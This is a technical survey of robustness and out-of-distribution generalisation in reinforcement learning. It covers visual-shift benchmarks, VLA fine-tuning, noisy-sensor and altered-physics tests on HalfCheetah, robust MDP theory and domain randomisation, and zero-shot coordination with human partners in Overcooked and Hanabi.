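Suppose a robot hand learns to open a white door with a brass handle. A feature that locates yellow pixels predicts success just as well as one that detects the handle's shape. If someone paints the handle blue, only the shape feature still works. The background can also mislead a policy. For a walking robot, a floor pattern that slides past quickly may be a sign of high reward, although the pattern has nothing to do with walking. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) call this problem "observational overfitting" in *Look where you look!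 Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*.

Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, makes such features less useful. SVEA reduces the error

(Q(f(aug(o)), a) − y)²

where aug(o) is the altered image and y is the learning target from unaltered images. If the alteration changes the handle's colour at random, yellow pixels no longer predict y, but the handle's shape still does. Keeping the target free of alterations makes training more stable.

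Training on altered images protects a policy only against changes that resemble the alterations. DrQ-v2's random shifts teach a network to tolerate small displacements of the image, and a slight camera movement has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues attribute the methods' tolerance of easy camera changes to these shifts. The VRL3 result also fits this explanation, because VRL3 uses the same kind of shift and its training did not vary the colours.

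SGQN adds a penalty of

(Q(f(o), a) − Q(f(o ⊙ M), a))²

where M is a mask that keeps the most influential pixels and blacks out the rest. The encoder also learns to predict this mask from an altered image. The method depends on the early masks being roughly right, because it reinforces whatever they select. On the hand tasks, Yuan and colleagues credit its success with moved cameras to a better grasp of the objects' shapes and relative positions. It did worse in Habitat and CARLA, where the camera shows a cluttered first-person view without the robot in it. It also struggled in the harder test with walking robots, where the robot's colour was close to that of its surroundings. Its relative loss there was 79%, compared with 47% in the easier test.

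PIE-G avoids part of the problem because its encoder was trained on varied photographs before reinforcement learning began. It had the best results in Habitat and held up well under new colours on the hand tasks, but on dark, rainy roads in CARLA it scored 22, while SRM scored 45. Yuan and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs are rich in fine detail that is missing at night, whereas SRM trains on images with parts of the frequency range removed. With moving video backgrounds in Robosuite, SRM's score fell by 86%. These explanations fit the scores, but the benchmark doesn't test them separately.

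Camera changes also pose a different problem from colour changes. A policy can ignore the colour of a handle, because colour doesn't affect which way the hand should move. But after the camera swings round, a handle that appears 20 pixels to the left of the hand is in a different direction in the room than before, so the policy has to work out again where things are. This may be why PIE-G, SRM and SVEA all scored below plain VRL3 in the hard camera test.

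A policy can also look robust because it makes little use of the image. When Yuan and colleagues moved CARLA policies from highways to narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts, DrQ's score fell by 58%, while every other method's fell by more than 80%. But DrQ had scored only 38 in training, while most of the others had scored about 90. They suspect that DrQ had learned to choose its actions in much the same way whatever the image showed.

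Newer methods have raised the scores. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applied the RL-ViGen protocol to agents that plan with a learned model of their world. These agents use the model to predict the encoder's features several steps ahead, so a misread image can distort the whole plan. VIGOR trains the model to predict the same future features from a heavily altered image as from a lightly altered one. Across seven kinds of visual change, it averaged a return of 132 on four Robosuite tasks, compared with 92 for SRM and 41 for DrQ-v2. On six DeepMind Control tasks, the differences were proportionally smaller, with 778 for VIGOR, 752 for SRM and 626 for DrQ-v2.

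### A different robot arm

In another Robosuite test, Yuan and colleagues trained policies on one robot arm, the Panda, and then replaced it with two other models, the KUKA IIWA and the Kinova3. The controller took commands as changes from the arm's current pose, so the number of commands and their meaning stayed the same. All seven methods scored above 400 in training, but each lost about 75 to 84% of its return with the new arms. The four methods designed for visual robustness (SVEA, SRM, PIE-G and SGQN) fell to between 98 and 103, and DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL fell to between 76 and 91.

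The arm takes up much of the image, so a new arm gives the encoder unfamiliar input. Its joints can also move differently in response to the same command, which is a dynamics shift. The test changes both at once, but an experimenter could separate them by showing the policy images of the old arm while it controls the new one, and then doing the reverse. Training a policy on the new arm from the start would also help show how much of the drop in performance comes from the arm being harder to use.

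### State, observation or several changes at once

Colours raise the same labelling problem as weather. Wibowo and colleagues treat fixed colours as part of the initial state, and moving lights and video backgrounds as part of the dynamics. If colours instead count as part of the observation mechanism, as the camera does, PIE-G is fairly robust to some observation shifts and very fragile to others.

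Many conditions also combine several changes. Robosuite's medium level adds moving lights and a recoloured arm to the new background, and its hard level adds a video. The weather in the road-layout test is unclear because Yuan and colleagues describe it as hard rain at sunset in their main text but as unchanged from training in their appendix.

The labels "easy" and "hard" have no common scale either, so we can't conclude from the hand results that camera changes are generally worse than colour changes. In these results, the best method depended on the type of change. PIE-G beat SGQN by 60% to 32% under hard colour changes, but SGQN beat PIE-G by 51% to 16% under hard camera changes.

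### Pretrained robot models in 2025 and 2026

Many recent robot policies start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network trained on images and text from the internet and then on recorded robot demonstrations. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers can then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network based on whether its attempts at a task succeed or fail.

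Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared this kind of practice with further training on demonstrations. They trained OpenVLA, an open-source model, to pick up an object and place it on a plate in simulation. Training included 16 table appearances.

| Test condition | Success after reinforcement learning | Success after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 93.8% | 78.1% |
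| New table appearance | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 63.0% | 55.7% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 79.7% | 33.9% |

Reinforcement learning gave higher success rates than training on demonstrations throughout, but visual changes caused similar relative losses in both. Strong textures on the objects and arm, for example, caused relative losses of 33% after reinforcement learning and 29% after demonstrations. The difference was much larger for a new starting pose, with losses of 15% and 57%. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training adds visual robustness beyond the variety in the training images. Reinforcement learning does, however, take a robot through many positions that demonstrations never show.

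A broader benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result for vision. It tested RIPT-VLA, a model trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA trained on demonstrations. When the camera changed, RIPT-VLA's success rate fell from 97.5% to 58.3% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 59.7%. Both stayed above 85% under new lighting and backgrounds.

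Even the camera scores overstate robustness, because the test moved only the external camera and OpenVLA-OFT also has one on the robot's wrist. The success rate of a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, and consistently found that a pair reduced success more than two independent changes would. Two independent changes that each halve the success rate, for example, would leave a quarter of it. This is another reason not to use simple subtraction to work out how much each change contributed to the loss in a mixed RL-ViGen condition.

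In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of the same visual variety. During fine-tuning with PPO, they showed the model pairs of images. When only the background and irrelevant objects differed, the training pushed the model towards the same actions. When the target object had moved, it pushed the model towards different actions. Over four kinds of unfamiliar scene, average success rose from 77.9% to 87.0% for OpenVLA and from 46.3% to 62.9% for another model, π0.5. Under new lighting, π0.5 improved from 28.5% to 51.7%, although none of the pairs had varied the lighting. Most of the gain came from teaching the model what to ignore. Building the pairs required exact object outlines from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

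In a separate experiment, the same team trained π0.5 with camera rotations of up to 20 degrees. With ordinary PPO, success averaged 71% within that range but fell to 28% at 24 degrees and 21% at 28 degrees. Training with paired views of the same scene from different viewpoints raised success at those two angles to 38% and 33%.

Work on models trained only on demonstrations suggests that wider camera variety helps far more. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained with one camera position succeeded in 91.1% of trials from that position and 16.8% from others. Adding demonstrations from varied cameras raised success from other positions to 74.7% but lowered it from the original position to 78.7%. Training on matched views of the same moment, with a penalty for inconsistent actions, gave 94.2% from the original position and 87.2%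 from others. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), training on varied scenes raised a model's success rate under camera changes from 58.1% to 95.4%.

The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026), also trained without varied scenes, succeeded more often with a changed camera than with new lighting or backgrounds. Its success rate was 77.2% with a changed camera, 53.5% with new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds.

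## HalfCheetah: noisy sensors, noisy motors and altered physics

HalfCheetah is a simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg, confined to a vertical plane. Its policy takes 17 numbers as input, mostly joint angles and speeds, and sends a command between −1 and 1 to each of six motors. The reward at each step is the runner's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the runner lands on its back, so a return of 5,000 means an average speed of a little over five metres per second, and a runner that lies still scores about zero.

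Because the policy works from numbers and not from camera images, an experimenter can set the size of a disturbance exactly.

### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that adds disturbances to more than sixty existing tasks, including walking robots, robot hands and mazes. It uses three "disruptors". The observation disruptor alters the state or reward that reaches the agent. The action disruptor alters the policy's chosen action before it reaches the motors. The environment disruptor sets the physics that determine what happens next.

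The disturbances come in four modes:

- Random disturbance: noise, for example from a bell curve, at any of the three points.
- Adversarial disturbance: an opponent picks a harmful change within fixed limits.
- Internal dynamic shift: the robot's own body changes, for example its torso gets longer.
- External disturbance: the surroundings change, for example through wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

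The experimenter also decides whether to apply the disturbance during both training and testing or only during testing. Only the second option tests the policy out of distribution. If the same noise is also present during training, the policy has practised with it, and the score mainly measures how hard the noisy task is to learn.

### The same noise in different places

Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah without noise and then added noise to the sensors or the motors at test time. In a separate experiment, they added noise to the reward during training and tested the policies without any. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns:

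| Noise | Standard deviation | Return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| Sensors, test only | 0.10 | 901 | −84% |
| Sensors, test only | 0.15 | 616 | −89% |
| Motors, test only | 0.10 | 3,790 | −34% |
| Motors, test only | 0.15 | 3,072 | −47% |
| Reward, training only | 0.10 | 6,812 | +18% |
| Reward, training only | 0.15 | 6,351 | +10% |

Sensor noise of 0.10 slowed the runner from about six metres per second to about one, while motor noise of 0.10 reduced its return by only a third. But as Wibowo and colleagues point out, equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally strong shifts, so this doesn't show that policies tolerate bad motors better than bad sensors.

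Noise of 0.10 is in different units in the two tests. For a joint angle, measured in radians, it is an error of about six degrees. For a motor command, it is a twentieth of the available range. Sensor noise also passes through the policy network, which can magnify it. Suppose a motor command were the sum of all 17 readings. Independent errors of 0.10 in the readings would then produce an error of 0.10 × √17 ≈ 0.41 in the command, about four times as much as motor noise of 0.10. One fairer comparison would set the two noise levels so that they disturb the motor commands equally.

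Raising the noise level from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the score by another 718 points with motor noise but only 285 with sensor noise. This is probably because the runner with noisy sensors was already close to standing still, so its score couldn't fall much further.

The gains from reward noise come from policies trained with the noise and tested without it, so they aren't evidence of robustness. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances during training may improve performance under ideal conditions, but they used only three random seeds for each single-agent experiment, so some of the difference could be luck. They saw a similar effect in Walker2d, a two-legged walker with safety limits. One algorithm, PCRPO, did better when they disturbed its actions or its safety signal during training, but another, CRPO, quickly got worse.

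In the adversarial mode, a large language model altered the sensor readings of Ant, a four-legged robot. The model received the current readings and reward, and was instructed to return disturbed readings whenever the reward had risen. PPO's performance fell more under these attacks than under uniform noise of the same range, and it fell more when the attacks came every 100 steps than every 500. The language model was not trained to find the most damaging change, so an adversary trained to do so might do more harm.

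### Gravity, wind and body length

The benchmark's tests of altered physics used other robots. Gu and colleagues varied Ant's gravity between roughly one and two times its normal value, and its wind strength between 0.8 and 1.2. They also varied the torso length of Hopper, a one-legged robot, between 0.3 and 0.5, and its foot length between 0.29 and 0.49. The agents learned with OMPO, an algorithm intended for changing dynamics, but still did significantly worse than under stable conditions.

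These changes continued while the agents were learning, so this was not a zero-shot test, and some of the loss may arise because walking under double gravity is simply harder. (Multi-agent versions of HalfCheetah, in which separate agents control different joints, also lost performance under noise.)

### How much a small change can cost

Theory gives a limit on how much a policy can lose when the dynamics change. Let P be the training dynamics and P̂ the test dynamics, both averaged over the policy's choice of action. Their total variation distance in a state is

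½ Σ |P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)|

which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the runner stays upright with probability 0.95 in training and 0.94 in the test, and otherwise falls, the distance is 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance in any state.

Suppose the rewards are the same in both worlds and lie between 0 and R_max. The most a policy can earn is R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ). Write V(s) for its expected return from state s under the training dynamics and V̂(s) for the same policy's return under the test dynamics. The reward in s cancels, which leaves

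V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂)V + γ Σ P̂(V − V̂)

The sum with P − P̂ is the cost of a single step under the new dynamics. At worst, that step moves a share e of the probability from the most valuable state to a worthless one, which costs γeR_max/(1 − γ). The other sum is the loss from all later steps. If Δ is the largest loss from any state, this part is at most γΔ. Therefore

Δ ≤ γeR_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and so Δ ≤ γeR_max/(1 − γ)²

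With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. A policy can earn at most 100, so by this formula alone, a one-percent change in the dynamics could eliminate nearly all of its reward.

The true worst case is about half as bad. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give an example with two states. In training, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, so its value is 100. In the test, it has a 1% chance per step of dropping into a state with no reward and no exit. This lowers the value to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25, a loss of 49.75. Lobel and Parr prove that no other pair of worlds with the same e, γ and rewards gives a larger loss.

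The older formula overcounts because it assumes the new dynamics remove 1% of the full probability at every step, which adds up to 100% after 100 steps. In the example, each step removes only 1% of what remains, so the agent still has a 37% chance of being in the good state after 100 steps.

| Change per step, e | Older limit on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
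| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The two nearly agree for very small changes. This may be why *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that such bounds are structurally tight. But Lobel and Parr call the older bounds quite loose at large discount factors.

Both formulas give an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller. For example, it is zero if the dynamics change only next to a cliff that the policy never approaches. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) allows for this by averaging the change over the states and actions the policy meets. The formulas also compare the same policy in two worlds, so they don't show how well a different policy could do in the new one. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy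 for the training world falls short of the best policy for the test world by at most twice their limit. Here that is 99.5 out of 100, so the result guarantees very little.

Total variation is a poor measure of change for a robot like HalfCheetah. Its simulator is deterministic, so if slightly stronger gravity shifts the body by a fraction of a millimetre, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the robot had landed on its back. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Its bound requires the dynamics and the policy to be smooth. With γ = 0.99, the two together may magnify small differences by no more than about 1% per step. This condition can easily fail when a small difference determines whether a foot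 catches the ground or just misses it.

### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy is to vary the physics during training:

1. Choose the quantities that might differ and a range for each, such as friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal.
2. At the start of each episode, draw values from these ranges and set the simulator accordingly.
3. Let the policy act, and update it to increase its return.
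4. Repeat with new draws, then freeze the policy and test it.

This procedure maximises the average of J(π, c), the return of policy π in context c, over the distribution p from which the contexts are drawn. A policy that has no memory and doesn't receive the friction as an input needs a single way of running that works tolerably well in every context.

Randomisation works partly by bringing more test conditions inside the training range. A test at twice normal friction would still be out-of-distribution here.

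Averaging can also hide rare failures. Suppose a runner can learn one of two gaits, and a tenth of its training episodes take place on a slippery floor.

| Gait | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 92 | 20 |
| Careful | 70 | 60 | 69 | 60 |

Domain randomisation favours the fast gait, and would continue to do so until slippery floors made up about 43% of training.

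### Planning for the worst case

A robust decision process replaces the single transition function with a set U(s, a) of possible ones for each state and action. The agent picks an action, an imaginary adversary picks the most harmful member of the set, and the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

When there are few states and actions, a computer can solve this by iteration. It starts with a guess for every V(s). For each state and action, it finds the transition function in U(s, a) that gives the lowest value. It then picks the action whose lowest value is highest and uses that value as the new V(s). Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge. In Lobel and Parr's example, if the set includes every change of up to 0.01, the adversary picks the 1% chance of dropping into the worthless state, and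 the good state's robust value is 50.25.

Such a sweep through all states is impossible for a walking robot. One substitute is to train a second network as the adversary, as a method called ATLA does, alternating between training the agent and training the adversary. But protection against one kind of disturbance may not carry over to others. Gu and colleagues tested ATLA on robot-arm tasks in which two features of the scene changed together, such as the distance of a door and the height of its handle. RSC, a method that generates extra training data, kept its rewards more stable than ATLA did.

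The usual objection to worst-case training is that it makes policies too cautious. The careful gait scores 30 points lower on a normal floor in exchange for protection against a slippery one that the runner may never encounter. The equation adds to this caution because it lets the adversary choose the physics separately for each state and action. The adversary can make gravity strong whenever the runner lifts a foot and weak whenever it needs grip, which happens in no real place.

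One reply is that the problem is the chosen set of conditions, not worst-case training itself. If measurements show that the floor never gets that slippery, the engineer can remove the slippery case, and worst-case training will pick the fast gait. The engineer can also require gravity to stay constant throughout an episode, but the problem then no longer splits into separate choices for each state and is harder to solve. If a fall would destroy the robot, the owner may want a cautious policy, but could also include the cost of a new robot in the reward.

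Gu and colleagues also mention one compromise between the average and the worst case, conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. A smaller share gives a more cautious measure. If a tenth of the episodes are slippery, the careful gait scores higher over the worst tenth, by 60 to 20, but the fast gait scores higher over the worst half, by 84 to 68.

Another option is the minimax-regret training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used against goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the set also includes sheer ice, on which both gaits score 0. Both now have the same worst-case score, so that score gives no reason to prefer either. Regret measures how far a gait falls short of the best available one, so on ice it is 0 for both. Minimax regret still favours the careful gait, because it falls 30 points short on a normal floor while the fast gait falls 40 short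 on a slippery one.

### Learning nearby physics from a single setting

Domain randomisation needs a simulator that can run under many settings. Chapman and colleagues trained in only one and used the equations of motion to calculate what would have happened under slightly different physics. Their method, context sample enhancement, takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), picks a small change Δc in the context, and shifts the next state to

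s′ + (∂s′/∂c) Δc

It corrects the reward in the same way, labels the step with the new context, and trains the policy on it.

In the pendulum task, for example, a simulation step lasts 0.02 seconds. If the pendulum is horizontal and one metre long, raising gravity by 0.1 adds 0.003 radians per second to its speed after one step. The method adds this amount to the recorded speed and trains as if the step came from a world with stronger gravity.

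The correction is linear, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows. The effect of gravity on the pendulum is proportional to 1/length. Lengthening the pendulum from 1 to 1.1 metres multiplies this effect by 0.909, while the linear correction gives 0.9. At 1.2 metres the true factor is 0.833 and the correction gives 0.8, so doubling the change makes the error nearly four times as large. Chapman and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth problems, the error in the policy's estimated returns grows at most with the square of the change. A grid-world experiment with slippery ground showed the same pattern.

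The experiments compared the method with ordinary training and with local domain randomisation, which ran the simulator at contexts up to 0.1 away from the training one. Ten policies were trained with each method, and each policy was tested on 64 runs. All the policies received the context as an input, so they didn't have to infer the physics. When gravity or the target torque changed in the pendulum task, the method and local domain randomisation both consistently beat ordinary training. At torques above 0.6, the method's calculated samples also did better than local domain randomisation.

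Larger changes gave mixed results. Ordinary training did best when the pendulum's mass was above about 1.6, compared with 1 in training. It also did best when gravity changed in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart. Gravity in that task was 10 in training, so practice with values within 0.1 of that covered a change of only about 1%.

Their HalfCheetah experiment changed the target speed, not the physics, so it tested the policies on a new reward. After training at a target of 2, policies from both alternatives did nearly as well at targets between 0 and 2, while policies from ordinary training did worse. Above 2.6, ordinary training was again the best.

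### Tape: new laws instead of new settings

All these tests change the numbers in the physical laws but keep their form. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests policies on laws they did not encounter in training. The world is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then a rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. It observes the cells and the time, but not the rule.

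Each training episode uses a rule drawn at random from the training set, and the test uses 30 rules that are not in that set. The observations, actions and goal stay the same. Pan trained every type of agent with 20 random seeds, for 200,000 steps each. The table shows how often the agents cleared the row.

| Agent | Training rules | Held-out rules | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34% |
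| Same, with randomly altered observations (RAD) | 8.2% | 5.6% | 32% |
| Same, with a learned summary of recent steps (PEARL) | 7.4% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Learned world model (DreamerV3) | 6.2% | 3.6% | 42% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 6.9% | 4.0% | 42% |
| Controller that infers the rule | 27.3% | 20.2% | 26% |

The added domain randomisation did not help PPO. All the agents had already trained under varied rules, so a lack of variety alone does not explain the failure.

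The last controller in the table has a large advantage because its designer built in the knowledge that some three-cell rule governs the row. It assigns a probability to each candidate rule, updates the probabilities after every step, and picks actions that make progress or help to identify the rule. It did far better than the other agents on held-out rules, but its success rate also fell by about a quarter.

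Some of the loss probably occurs because the held-out rules are harder. Of the 30 held-out rules, 22 are chaotic, meaning that they keep scrambling the row. Pan also tested a planner that knows the true rule and, before each move, tries 512 random eight-step action sequences. It cleared the row in 18.7% of episodes overall. In a small check with one episode per held-out rule, it succeeded on one of two stable rules, one of six periodic rules and none of the 22 chaotic ones. Comparing the planner's success on training and held-out rules would help show how much of the loss comes from harder rules and how much from a failure to generalise.

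The low scores also reflect weak learning. Under rule 204, every cell keeps its value, so an agent can win by flipping the ones to zeros one at a time. Pan trained two versions of deep Q-learning on this rule alone, with no shift, and both had a success rate of 0.00. On a shorter row of 16 cells, the RAD version again scored 0.00 on this rule, while PEARL succeeded every time.

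## Overcooked: new partners and new kitchens

Overcooked is a video game in which players share a kitchen and try to serve as many meals as they can before time runs out. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified two-player version to test how well the agents they trained cooperate with people (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019).

The kitchen is a small grid. At each step, a player moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it, such as a supply of onions. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and an episode lasts 400 steps. There are five standard kitchens:

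- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one player in a better position to fetch onions and the other in a better position to deliver soup.
- Coordination Ring makes both players travel around a loop.
- Forced Coordination separates the players, so neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards players who pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

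The HalfCheetah tests changed the body or its surroundings. Pairing a policy with a new partner in one of these kitchens is a co-player shift, because only the other cook's behaviour changes.

### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with PPO in self-play and others in a population of three that practised with one another. They also built two models of human players using behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded moves. They had recordings of 12 to 17 two-person games for each kitchen, and trained each model on a separate half. They then trained a third type of agent with one model as its partner, and kept the other model for testing.

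The self-play and population agents did very well with the partners they had trained with. With the test model, they struggled to match even a network that copied human moves. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the human model is a worse cook than a trained agent. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test model. It scored lower than the self-play pairs, but well above the self-play agents when they were paired with the same model. Agents that had practised with the other human model came closer to that agent's score.

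The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. Their advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers removed games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the p-value was 0.06.

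The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when somebody was blocking it. People noticed this and moved aside, which the human model could not learn to do. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

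Self-play had already produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, although those agents had not practised with people either. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why self-play can work against human opponents but fail with human partners. In the competitive game, the agent picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the option that yields 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but it gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake. A partner's mistakes can hurt the agent because it planned for the best case, whereas an opponent's can't if it has correctly planned for the worst.

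### Ten levers

Coordination can fail even if neither player makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game for two strangers. Each must choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. The payoff is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

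In self-play, two agents that train together settle on one of the 1.0 levers. Which one depends on chance, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both chose the odd lever, they would get 0.9 every time. They never learn to do this in self-play, because agents that train together can coordinate on a 1.0 lever and get a higher reward.

Other-play changes what the agents are trained to maximise. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

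E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

where Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ relabels states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the rules unchanged:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

and likewise for rewards and observations. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers in any way, but it must leave the 0.9 lever where it is. A policy that picks the third lever therefore meets a partner that picks any of the nine with equal probability. If both players choose the odd lever with probability p, their expected payoff is

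0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

which is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1. The odd lever would remain the better choice as long as it paid more than 0.11.

Each agent sees its own random relabelling of the game in every training episode. This is a form of domain randomisation that varies the partner's conventions instead of the physics. The designer has to know the game's symmetries beforehand.

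Other-play also requires something in the game to stand out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five equally good ones. Other-play agents matched only at the rate of chance, even with their training partners. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner's network was directing its attention, and trained it to follow that attention towards a card. With this change, separately trained agents matched in 82% of games. The method depends on information about the partner's attention that a human would not automatically provide.

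### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in the right order, and can score up to 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three misplayed cards.

Hu and colleagues tested SAD, then the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game, and a version of SAD with an auxiliary task that trains the network to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or still unknown. They then added other-play to both, using the fact that swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. For each method, they trained 12 agents with different random seeds and network designs and tested them in every pairing. The scores form a cross-play matrix with one row and one column for each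 agent, where the diagonal contains the self-play scores and the other cells contain the cross-play scores.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show which agents can work with a stranger. The auxiliary task alone helped more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which leaves less room for private codes. For example, one SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained SAD agent understood the same hint as "play your second card".

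Other-play does not rule out every private code. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play allows this because swapping the colours does not change the rule.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A good cross-play score among agents trained by the same method can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will play with people.

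### Training with many partners

Hu and colleagues also tried training Hanabi agents in populations, but cross-play remained poor. Populations have been more successful in Overcooked, where Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained.
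3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to cooperate with partners drawn from them at random.

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. The different seeds provide different conventions, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill. In ordinary population training, all the agents learn together and tend to end up playing the same way.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of partner it had not trained with. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode across five kitchens.

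| Training partners | With a human model | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained versions, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three versions, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving the unfinished partners out of training cut deliveries with the human model by more than half. Varying the partners' networks made up for some of this loss, but did not help when the unfinished partners were included.

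This result bears on a doubt Carroll and colleagues raised about their own experiment. A model cloned from human play acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so a learner that practises with it meets a wider range of situations. That alone might explain the benefit, whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning algorithm that can cope with any situation also did badly with the human model. But an untrained partner has no convention for the learner to pick up, so at least some of its value in fictitious co-play probably comes from the unusual situations it creates. It also gives the learner practice in doing most of the work itself, which is useful with a weak partner.

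In a study with 114 people, fictitious co-play agents scored significantly higher than agents from self-play, population training or training with a human model. People also strongly preferred them as partners. But the human models were based on only five games per kitchen, compared with 12 to 17 in the study by Carroll and colleagues. With more recordings, the agents trained with a human model might have scored closer to the fictitious co-play agents.

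A population of agents that all maximise the same reward still lacks partners with other priorities. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper's remedy, hidden-utility self-play, adds partners with their own preferences to the training population, even if those preferences earn less reward.

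Another approach is to search for partners with different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does this with a method called CoMeDi and tests it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. People scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner. Of the four agents tested, only CoMeDi beat this, although the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

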